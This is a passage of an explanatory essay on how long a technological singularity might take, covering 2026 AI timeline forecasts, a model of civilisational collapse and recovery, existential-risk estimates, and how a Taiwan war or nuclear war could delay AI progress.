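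The other weakness is that the question about every task told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had set the same condition in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. A respondent who thought a nuclear war likely in 2035 was supposed to ignore that risk when answering. The dates therefore apply only if no such catastrophe happens, and quoting them without that condition misrepresents them.

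### Estimates from 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 came after all of those surveys and are a good reason to suspect the researchers' dates are too late. How much too late is less clear, because an AI can improve very quickly at mathematics while still failing at some ordinary occupation.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress in AI don't necessarily expect it to transform the economy. A team led by Ezra Karger asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI progress up to 2030. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. Slow economic growth would not rule out an intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories.

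The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest serious estimates, and it has been shortening them. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date marks when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes, but it listed what it called huge weaknesses in the group's original method. The method extrapolated the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough to replace the engineers.

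By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* explains that they changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A superhuman AI researcher would only begin the feedback loop, and superintelligence would come later, if at all.

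Two other writers who take short timelines seriously are more cautious. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting. In June, Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He attributed the remaining 25%, for later dates, partly to the possibility that he was fundamentally wrong about everything and partly to respect for intelligent people who regard AI as a normal technology.

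The best reason to expect a longer wait is how AI performs in real work. METR measures AI by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete, and the shortest forecasts have relied heavily on extending the trend in that measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared this trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI could complete only much shorter pieces of real research. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

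If Naam is right, the 2027 dates are too early. But if the messy tasks AI can handle are several times shorter than expected, and AI is still improving, it might need a few more years or perhaps a few decades, and nothing in the data suggests it would take centuries.

### What remains of the case for a very long wait

In 2009 a wait of millennia was a reasonable possibility because nobody knew how to build human-level AI, but that reason has almost gone. The elapsed-time rule gave a 5% chance of a wait of over 1,000 years. If the progress of the past few years was twenty times less likely in a world where human-level AI was a millennium away than in one where it was closer, that chance should fall to about a quarter of one per cent. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the true factor seems likely to be larger.

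Alexander's reasons for a later date mostly suggest delays of years or decades. AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where it has fewer examples to learn from. AI may also need a better kind of memory, or progress may slow when the supply of computing power tightens around 2028. None of these problems seems likely to take a thousand years to solve if civilisation keeps working on them.

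In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes and answers a more general objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually surpass humans in the same sense. This answers the first half of the objection. The second half is about speed, since an AI that had to wait five years for the result of each important experiment would still get twenty results in a century.

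A longer wait is more plausible after human-level AI than before it. Aaronson and Yudkowsky were talking about superintelligence, and nobody has observed how quickly AI improves once it does nearly all AI research. The most pessimistic software estimates imply that a millionfold gain in capability would take thousands of years if computing power never grew. Human-level AI could then be an everyday tool for centuries without a singularity. More chips would shorten that wait, so it would last millennia only if returns were poor and civilisation stopped adding computing power.

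## How does the risk of collapse change the expected date?

Those waiting times all assume that nothing interrupts the research. A civilisation that needs a thousand more years of work is more likely to collapse before it finishes than one that needs thirty, and it would then have to rebuild and try again. The risk of collapse therefore matters much more when the singularity is far away, and a simple model can quantify the difference.

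### A model of interrupted progress

Let c be the chance per year that civilisation collapses, D the years of unbroken progress still needed for a singularity, and R the years survivors would take to return to today's level after a collapse. Suppose that a collapse erases all progress made after today, so survivors still need the full D years after they recover. The model is only an illustration. It keeps c constant, although the risk may rise with technology, and it assumes that no second collapse happens during a recovery.

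Civilisation gets through one year without a collapse with probability 1 − c, and through D years with probability (1 − c)^D. For small c this is very nearly

chance of arriving without a collapse = e^(−cD)

Call this chance p. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so success takes 1/p attempts on average, and all but the last end in collapse. The average number of collapses is therefore 1/p − 1, which equals e^(cD) − 1. Collapses happen once every 1/c working years on average, so that many collapses correspond to (e^(cD) − 1)/c working years, including the final successful run. Each collapse also costs R years of recovery. Adding the two gives

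mean wait = (e^(cD) − 1)(1/c + R)

Take a yearly risk of 1 in 500 and a recovery time of 300 years, both chosen only because they are round numbers.

| D, years of unbroken progress needed | Chance of no collapse | Mean wait in years | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | about 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 82% | about 177 | 100 |
| 500 | 37% | about 1,375 | about 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 14% | about 5,100 | about 3,700 |

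D is 33 times larger in the bottom row than in the top row, but the mean wait is about a hundred times longer. If D were 10,000 years, well within the range Aaronson considered possible in 2009, the mean wait would be about 390 billion years, many times the age of the universe.

The mean and the median differ because a few very long waits raise the mean. In the top row, 94% of possible histories contain no collapse and take exactly 30 years. The other 6% take about 364 years on average, which raises the mean to about 50. No history in the model takes 50 years, because the wait is either 30 years or more than 330. If recovery took 3,000 years instead of 300, the mean would rise to about 216 years and the median would still be 30. The median is therefore the better guide to what will probably happen, but judging the worst cases requires estimates of how likely a collapse is and how long recovery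 would take.

The same mathematics applies to computers that crash during a long job. *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals in Distributed Stream Processing* (2019) accounts for machines that fail again during recovery and have to restart it. If civilisation can likewise collapse again while recovering, the factor 1/c + R becomes e^(cR)/c, which makes every mean wait in the table about 14% longer.

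### How much does a collapse erase?

Computer scientists also distinguish failures by how much work they destroy. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) contrasts a job that must restart from the beginning with one that can resume where it stopped. For example, a file transfer must restart if it breaks off and discards everything already received.

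If knowledge survives a collapse and people lose only time, civilisation can resume. It then needs D working years in total, during which it suffers cD collapses on average, each costing R years:

mean wait if only time is lost = D(1 + cR)

With the same inputs, this gives 48 years for D = 30, close to the 50 in the table. A collapse within the next thirty years could erase at most thirty years of progress, much less than the three centuries needed to rebuild. Saved research would help mainly by speeding up rebuilding. For D = 1,000, the wait falls from 5,100 years to 1,600, because without saved research each collapse may erase many centuries of work.

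Real survivors would probably keep some of their ancestors' knowledge. A computer can limit its losses by saving its work at intervals, and *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) compares this method, called checkpointing, with restarting. Suppose the thousand years of progress came in ten stages of a hundred years, and no collapse could erase a completed stage. The mean wait would be ten times the 177 years in the table, or about 1,770 years. Permanent records of each century's work would therefore remove most of the extra delay, even if each collapse erased everything since the last record.

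Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated partial losses of this kind in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They followed ten imagined futures for a thousand years. The yearly risk of sudden collapse ranged from zero to 0.5%, recovery was delayed by up to a century, and between a fifth and all of technology survived. The civilisations were active about 38% to 100% of the time. If collapses paused progress without undoing any of it, a civilisation active 38% of the time would take about 79 years to make thirty years of progress.

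These results depend heavily on the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues derived from the stories behind their scenarios, not from observation. Their highest yearly risk of collapse, 1 in 200, was paired with a recovery delay of only 50 years. With those figures, the restart formula gives a mean wait of about 40 years if a civilisation needs 30 unbroken years (D = 30), but about 37,000 years if it needs 1,000 (D = 1,000). The second wait is so long because a civilisation that collapses on average once every 200 years rarely gets 1,000 unbroken years, even if it recovers quickly each time.

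### When nobody knows D

The table treats D as known, but nobody knows how much research remains. Suppose instead that D follows an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily less likely, with an average of 400 years. With the same risk and recovery time as in the table, the mean wait is 3,200 years, compared with about 980 if D were exactly 400 years. If the average of D is 500 years or more, the mean wait is infinite.

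This follows from Asmussen and colleagues' result that an uncertain job length can make the average completion time infinite even though every job eventually finishes. Larger values of D are less likely, but the wait grows exponentially with D. If the wait grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, the average is infinite. The mean wait is therefore a poor summary for anyone as unsure about D as Aaronson was in 2009.

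The infinite average also assumes that D stays the same in every attempt. A rebuilt civilisation might find a different route to AI, with a different length. If each attempt drew a new D from the distribution with an average of 500 years, the mean wait would be 800 years, because a shorter D could follow a long one. But if D is large because superintelligence is very hard to build, every later civilisation would face the same difficulty.

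### Collapses without a recovery

The analysis so far assumes that every collapse ends in recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the length of a collapse from the possibility of recovery, since a civilisation might remain in ruins for centuries and still be able to rebuild. The recovery time R covers only the length, so the analysis must also include u, the share of collapses from which civilisation never recovers, including those that end in extinction.

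Each attempt can then end in three ways. It reaches a singularity with probability p, ends in a final collapse with probability (1 − p)u, or ends in a collapse that returns civilisation to the starting point. Because the last outcome only leads to another attempt, the chance of ever arriving depends on the other two:

chance of eventual arrival = p / (p + (1 − p)u)

If one collapse in ten is final, this chance is about 99% for D = 30, 98% for D = 100, 85% for D = 500 and 61% for D = 1,000. A singularity a thousand years away is therefore much less likely than one thirty years away, even if both are equally possible to build.

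Final collapses also make the average wait misleadingly short, because the average leaves out civilisations that collapsed repeatedly until one collapse was final. For D = 1,000, civilisations that reach a singularity take about 3,260 years on average, compared with 5,100 when every collapse ends in recovery.

### Must the cycle of collapses end?

If every collapse ends in recovery and p never changes, a singularity is eventually certain in the model. Bostrom argues more generally that a cycle of recurrent collapse ends with probability one, in posthumanity or extinction, unless the chance of breaking out of it falls towards zero fast enough.

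The chance of breaking out falls "fast enough" if it leaves some chance that the pattern continues for ever. The chance that the pattern continues through n cycles is the product of the chances that it continues through each one. If the chance of breaking out is always 1%, the product is 0.99^n, which shrinks to zero. The product can shrink to zero even if the chance of breaking out keeps falling. With chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is 1/(n + 1). But with chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it falls only towards one-half, so the pattern has an even chance of continuing for ever.

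Bostrom thought an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a very peculiar cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, even those that understood the danger and tried to prevent it, yet never kill everyone. If the cause depended on particular leaders or weapons, some civilisation would eventually avoid them.

Running out of resources is a more plausible candidate. In one of the futures that Blanco and colleagues simulated, an authoritarian world starts with enough resources for about 333 years, and each recovery restores only 15% of the original stock, enough for about 50 years. Suppose such a world needed a hundred unbroken years to reach a singularity and lost all its progress in each collapse. If a disaster ended its first attempt before the hundred years were up, every later attempt would run out of resources halfway. The chance of reaching a singularity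 would be zero after the first cycle, and only extinction could end the cycle of collapse and recovery. Their simulation is less bleak because 60% of technology survives each collapse.

Even if repeated collapse and recovery is certain to end, it could go on for a very long time. If each cycle lasts about 800 years and has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a singularity, the average wait is about 800,000 years. Extinction could well come first, so Bostrom's argument only weakly supports the claim that a singularity must come.

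### What the published estimates measure

No published figure gives c directly. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* cautions that some studies of these dangers measure extinction, some global catastrophe and some the collapse of civilisation. The best-known estimates of overall risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters debated threats to humanity between June and October 2022.

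| Estimate | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, next hundred years | 1 in 6 | Permanent loss of humanity's potential |
| Tournament experts, by 2100 | 20% | More than 10% of people dying within five years |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | 9% | More than 10% of people dying within five years |
| Tournament experts, by 2100 | 6% | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left |
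| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | 1% | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left |

Only Ord's estimate mentions collapse. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, his definition covers extinction, "unrecoverable collapse" and "unrecoverable dystopia", so a nuclear war that set civilisation back three hundred years would not count. Ord's figure is therefore closer to the risk of an unrecoverable collapse, c times u, than to the risk of any collapse, c.

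Most of Ord's one-in-six risk comes from AI. He gave a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with ours. If such an AI had improved itself far beyond human level, the catastrophe would be a singularity rather than an obstacle to one. His estimates for other risks, the largest being about 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, combine to roughly 9% a century. If that risk stayed constant and every such catastrophe permanently ended technological progress, the chance of progress ending would be about 3% over thirty years and 61% over a thousand.

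Ord said each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* found this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject and suggested that uncertainty across several powers of ten might be reasonable. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord later judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He also knew of no solid account of how a war with the arsenals of the time could permanently end civilisation. That is a reason to keep u low for nuclear war, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

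The tournament's catastrophe figures, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, measure deaths. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the definition of a catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity within a five-year period. That is about 800 million people, some thirty times the number Ord suggests Covid may have killed. A pandemic on that scale would count as a catastrophe, but factories and laboratories might reopen within a few years. On the other hand, a breakdown of industry that killed people slowly might never reach 10% in any five-year period. The catastrophe figures probably overstate the risk of collapse, although they are not a strict upper limit.

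Comparing forecasts of catastrophe and extinction gives a rough idea of u. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074%. By those figures, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction. This could be too low an estimate of u, because many catastrophes would not cause a collapse and because survivors of a collapse might fail to rebuild.

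The experts were far more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They suggest that the participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement pays unusual attention to these risks.

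Track records don't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. On these short-range questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to their views of long-range risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

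The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. AI specialists gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while superforecasters gave about 2%. Much of the gap between their totals therefore concerns AI catastrophes, which might follow a singularity instead of delaying it. The groups probably disagree less about other causes of collapse than the totals suggest.

Even the full gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates matters little if D is short. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 20% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 350, and the superforecasters' 9% is about 1 in 830. If every such catastrophe caused a collapse with a 300-year recovery and no lasting progress, the mean wait for D = 30 would be about 58 years on the experts' estimate and 42 on the superforecasters'. For D = 1,000, it would be about 10,700 and 2,650 years.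 If only one catastrophe in four caused a collapse, a fraction chosen for illustration, the waits for D = 1,000 would fall to about 1,770 and 1,270 years.

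## How long would the loss of chip production delay AI?

A disaster could delay a singularity without bringing down civilisation. Very few factories can make the chips that leading AI systems run on, and most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war there could deprive AI of these chips, its main input, while leaving governments, universities and most industries intact. Estimates of how long the shortage would last range from about 20 months to about 15 years.

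### Where advanced chips come from

Most companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia, don't own chip factories, which are called fabs. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Machines in the foundry's fab coat a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it from a plate called a photomask, etch the pattern into the surface and add material for the next layer. Finishing a disc takes hundreds of steps and several months. Workers then cut it into chips, test them and package them. An AI chip's package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

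Several of these stages depend on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns at scale, according to the think tank Defense Priorities. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese firms dominate the supply of light-sensitive chemicals.

The tightest bottleneck in chip production is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made roughly 92% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Fortune (2023). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the same percentage as Taiwan's share of leading-edge production in 2019, so the figure is older than Fortune's date suggests. A more recent summary on the industry forum SemiWiki puts Taiwan's share at roughly 90%. Taiwan produces an even larger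 share of advanced AI chips, virtually all of them according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

Chip production outside Taiwan is growing. TSMC's plant in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025 ("nanometre" labels now mark generations of technology, not actual sizes). But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that these chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence before 2030. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (December 2025) reported that TSMC would open a second Arizona plant sooner than planned and make more advanced chips in Japan.

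TSMC's rivals have also improved, and are now closer to TSMC in technology than in volume. In April 2024 Intel ranked last of the three companies that mass-produced advanced processors and made none of the most advanced ones, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. By 2026 TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all started 2-nanometre-class production, according to Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore*, although Samsung was still trying to raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

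An invasion would probably cut off most of Taiwan's chips for everyone, even if China won. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would leave the fabs "not operable", because they need constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. Defense Priorities makes the same argument.

### Why chip factories are fragile

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* examines the chip industry's weak points and argues that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories. Production is concentrated largely because factories are so expensive. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2015 TSMC was preparing one projected to cost more than $26 billion. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

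Money cannot quickly replace experience either. In many industries, products become cheaper and better as a factory makes more of them, so a new plant's products are at first worse and more expensive than an old one's, even if the machines are identical. Chips are an extreme case, because a single mistake in hundreds of steps can make a chip worthless.

Gwern's best evidence comes from accidents. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant needed two days to return to full operation, and the accident cut its output for the quarter by 20% and world output by 7.5%. In 1993 an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant wiped out at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. The average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, much of it because buyers feared a shortage, although the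 industry identified plenty of substitutes within a week.

The floods in Thailand in October 2011 had a longer effect. They struck the centre of a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. The storage company Backblaze paid about 4 cents a gigabyte just before the floods and didn't see that price again until September 2013. Once prices began falling again, they fell more slowly than before the floods. Gwern had predicted that they would fall at their old rate, and a sceptic might have expected them to fall faster for a while as manufacturers applied the research done in the meantime.

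The floods cannot explain all of that slowdown. Mergers had reduced the industry to three manufacturers, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Still, the case is a good reason not to assume an interrupted technology will quickly return to its old trend. The Thai factories also kept their engineers, which Taiwan's might not.

### Twenty months or fifteen years?

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites another report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. This is a reasonable guess for matching TSMC's technology, especially now that Intel and Samsung have reached the 2-nanometre class, but matching its output would take longer. A rival could learn to make equally good chips in that time and still have far too few factories.

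A new advanced fab takes three to five years to become operational, even if the workers, materials and equipment are available, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. The equipment might not be available. If a war destroyed 150 of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and ASML could build 50 a year, replacing them would take its entire output for three years.

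Existing fabs could not fill the gap quickly. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that one manufacturer's processors are not direct substitutes for another's in a shortage. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's or Intel's process. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected those companies to have no spare capacity. The US-Taiwan Business Council thinks replacing Taiwan's chips would be nearly impossible, even over several years. Tom's Hardware reported an expert warning that one well-placed missile could stop the supply of new iPhones for three years.

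The estimate of 15 years is a judgement from a 2022 discussion among semiconductor specialists, not the result of a model. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls that discussion "more apocalyptic". In the scenario discussed, war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry, and world production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and recovering the engineers' know-how would take decades.

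A 15-year setback seems too pessimistic for a war confined to Taiwan. TSMC had about 60% of the foundry market in 2023, according to Microwave Journal, and companies such as Intel and Samsung also make their own chips. Output could fall to its level of twenty years earlier only if a lack of Taiwanese materials also closed fabs in other countries for years. This was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, because several Taiwanese suppliers have since been setting up large facilities in Arizona. A 15-year setback is easier to believe if war also stops chip production in South Korea, a scenario Tom's Hardware has discussed, because that would remove Samsung's fabs and most of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory.

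If only Taiwan's production were lost, the most reasonable estimate is three to five years of severe shortage, because it is based on known construction times. The other two figures depend on assumptions about technology or about industry collapsing elsewhere.

### Progress without new chips

Several years without new chips would delay AI by less time than that, because laboratories would still have their existing chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms.

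A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If the stock stops growing for L years while algorithms improve as before, effective compute still triples each year, and the world ends up behind by a factor of 2^L. Measured in years of normal sixfold growth, that shortfall is

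delay = L × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 L

But algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers test them by running experiments on chips. If they improved by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) a year instead of 3, the delay would be about 0.69 L.

| Time without growth in computing power | Delay if algorithms improve as before | Delay if they improve at half the pace | Delay if they stop improving |
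|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 8 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 3 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 15 years | 5.8 years | 10.4 years | 15 years |

The half-pace column seems the best estimate, although the exact pace is a guess. On that assumption, a shortage of three to five years would delay AI by roughly two to three and a half years.

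Computing power would still grow somewhat. If the stock had been doubling every year and Taiwan supplied nine-tenths of new chips, the remaining tenth would increase the stock by about 10% in the first year. Laboratories could also buy older kinds of chip. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, thought that training a leading model on them might cost up to 10 to 20 times as much. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, they would offset that extra cost in two to three years.

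The timing of the war also matters. Forethought considered it about as likely as not that software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. If they could, and AI were already doing nearly all AI research when the war began, the chips already in data centres might be enough for one.

The calculation could also be too optimistic. It assumes that the supply of computing power returns to its old rate of growth, which the supply of hard drives never did after the floods. If the stock afterwards doubled only every two years, each year's worth of progress would take about 15 months, and the delay would keep growing. The war could also destroy data centres and power stations, or ruin the companies that pay for AI. The loss of chips could cut world output by around 6% to 10%, according to remarks by the president of a Taiwanese research institute that Tom's Hardware relayed.

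### Would war speed up the research?

Wars also make governments spend heavily on research, and in the Second World War some of this research produced results very quickly. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and built an atomic bomb in roughly three years. British codebreakers built the electronic computer Colossus, and the American army paid for another, ENIAC. Wartime mass production also made some electronic parts cheap and reliable. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives the example of the 6J6, a small vacuum tube that made up 1,979 of the 3,474 tubes in the computer von Neumann's team built at Princeton after the war.

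Rubber is an even closer parallel. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber. The United States had made very little synthetic rubber until then, but within about two years it was making more than 700,000 tons a year. A government can therefore replace a vital import quickly if it spends enough and overrides commercial interests.

But American chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and no enemy was bombing their factories. Chip companies would need ASML's machines and engineers with years of practice, and a bigger budget would not produce either immediately. Bombing can also set back research, as it did in Germany. Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, and an Allied air raid destroyed it in 1943.

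Extra money would also matter less than it did in 1942. Nuclear research had been a small academic field before the Second World War, whereas private investors already spend enormous sums on AI. A war would more likely change who controls the chips, with governments taking over laboratories and reserving computing power for military work. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave only an 18% chance that a war would bring AI forward. The market is too small to be good evidence, but the figure seems about right for a war that destroys TSMC's fabs.

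### The odds of derailment, as they looked in 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the best-known attempt to include such shocks in an AI forecast. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was already in wide use. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, five of which were avoiding derailments, and got 0.4%.

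| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by early AGI, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

These five probabilities multiply to about 38%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a derailment was more likely than not. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe conflict by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a conflict would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war. They considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely cause.

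Critics objected that the dangers are connected. The First World War helped to cause the Depression, which helped to cause the Second. If all the derailments tended to happen in the same futures, the chance of avoiding them all could be as high as 70%, the same as the chance of avoiding war alone or regulation alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had tried to estimate each probability assuming the other derailments had not happened, which would justify multiplying them. They also thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. The first reply is correct in principle, but people find it hard to judge one danger while assuming that four others have not happened.

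A more damaging criticism is that AI could arrive despite a war, so avoiding one is not a necessary step. War is one of many influences on the date, and others, such as AI that speeds up its own development, bring the date forward. A forecast that has separate factors for delays but none for speed-ups will tend to put the date too late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that they had allowed for some acceleration within the technical steps. But their probabilities for those steps multiply to only about 1%, which looks far too low given the progress of the past three years.

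Their derailment figures also depend on the deadline. They expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline. They advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower the risk estimates substantially. If the risk is the same every year, a 40% chance of severe war by the end of 2042 is about 2.6% a year, or 8% over three years and 12% over five.

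### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Forecasts of a conflict have varied with the date, the forecasters and the wording of the question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected several, including some from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Manifold figures come from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. It gives the age of China's leader, Xi Jinping, as 72, so it was written between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

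| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | Six superforecasters | July 2021 | 14% |
| Invasion by 2030 | Metaculus | May 2023 | 29% |
| Invasion by 2035 | Metaculus | May 2023 | 40% |
| Blockade by 2035 | Metaculus | May 2023 | 45% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 22% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 37% |

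The five-year period covered by the superforecasters' forecast ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, the outcome they had thought most likely. The essay's author thought Manifold's 22% was a little high and had bet against it. Many of these forecasts give weight to 2027, the year by which Xi has ordered China's forces to be ready to invade, but that order doesn't mean China has decided to attack. On the other hand, the Manifold questions probably leave out blockades, which could also stop chip exports.

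If Manifold's 37% is right and a war would delay AI by two or three years, the risk pushes the average date back by about nine to thirteen months. The average delay is shorter if a singularity might come before the war. These figures assume the fighting stays conventional, since a nuclear exchange could destroy much more than chip factories.

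## How far would a nuclear war or a global famine set progress back?

A nuclear war could destroy chip factories, power grids, universities and harvests. The delay to a singularity would depend largely on how many cities burned and how much of their smoke rose high enough to block sunlight for years. It could be a year or two, a few decades, or as long as it takes to rebuild civilisation.

Nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, according to figures from Norwegian People's Aid and the Federation of American Scientists reported in Dnews' *«Καμπανάκι» για την αύξηση του αριθμού των πυρηνικών όπλων* (2026). About 4,012 were on missiles and submarines or at bomber bases, 108 more than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February.

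### From detonations to lost research

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, then a blast wave that knocks down buildings and starts more fires. Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled the famines that might follow several possible nuclear wars. They estimated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on Indian and Pakistani cities would kill 27 million people directly. In the largest war they modelled, bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, directly killing 360 million people.

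A nuclear weapon detonated high above a continent could also damage electronics across much of it. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and these electrons give off a powerful radio pulse as they curve through the Earth's magnetic field. A slower pulse then drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that connect them. In 1962 an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Engineers disagree about how many transformers a similar burst would ruin today. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, so replacing even a few hundred could take years, and data centres cannot run for long without the grid.

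Other losses would spread through trade and government. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, when governments were least able to cope. This is plausible because companies have built these systems for efficiency and keep little in reserve. But the resulting delay to progress is hard to estimate in years because so much depends on how people react.

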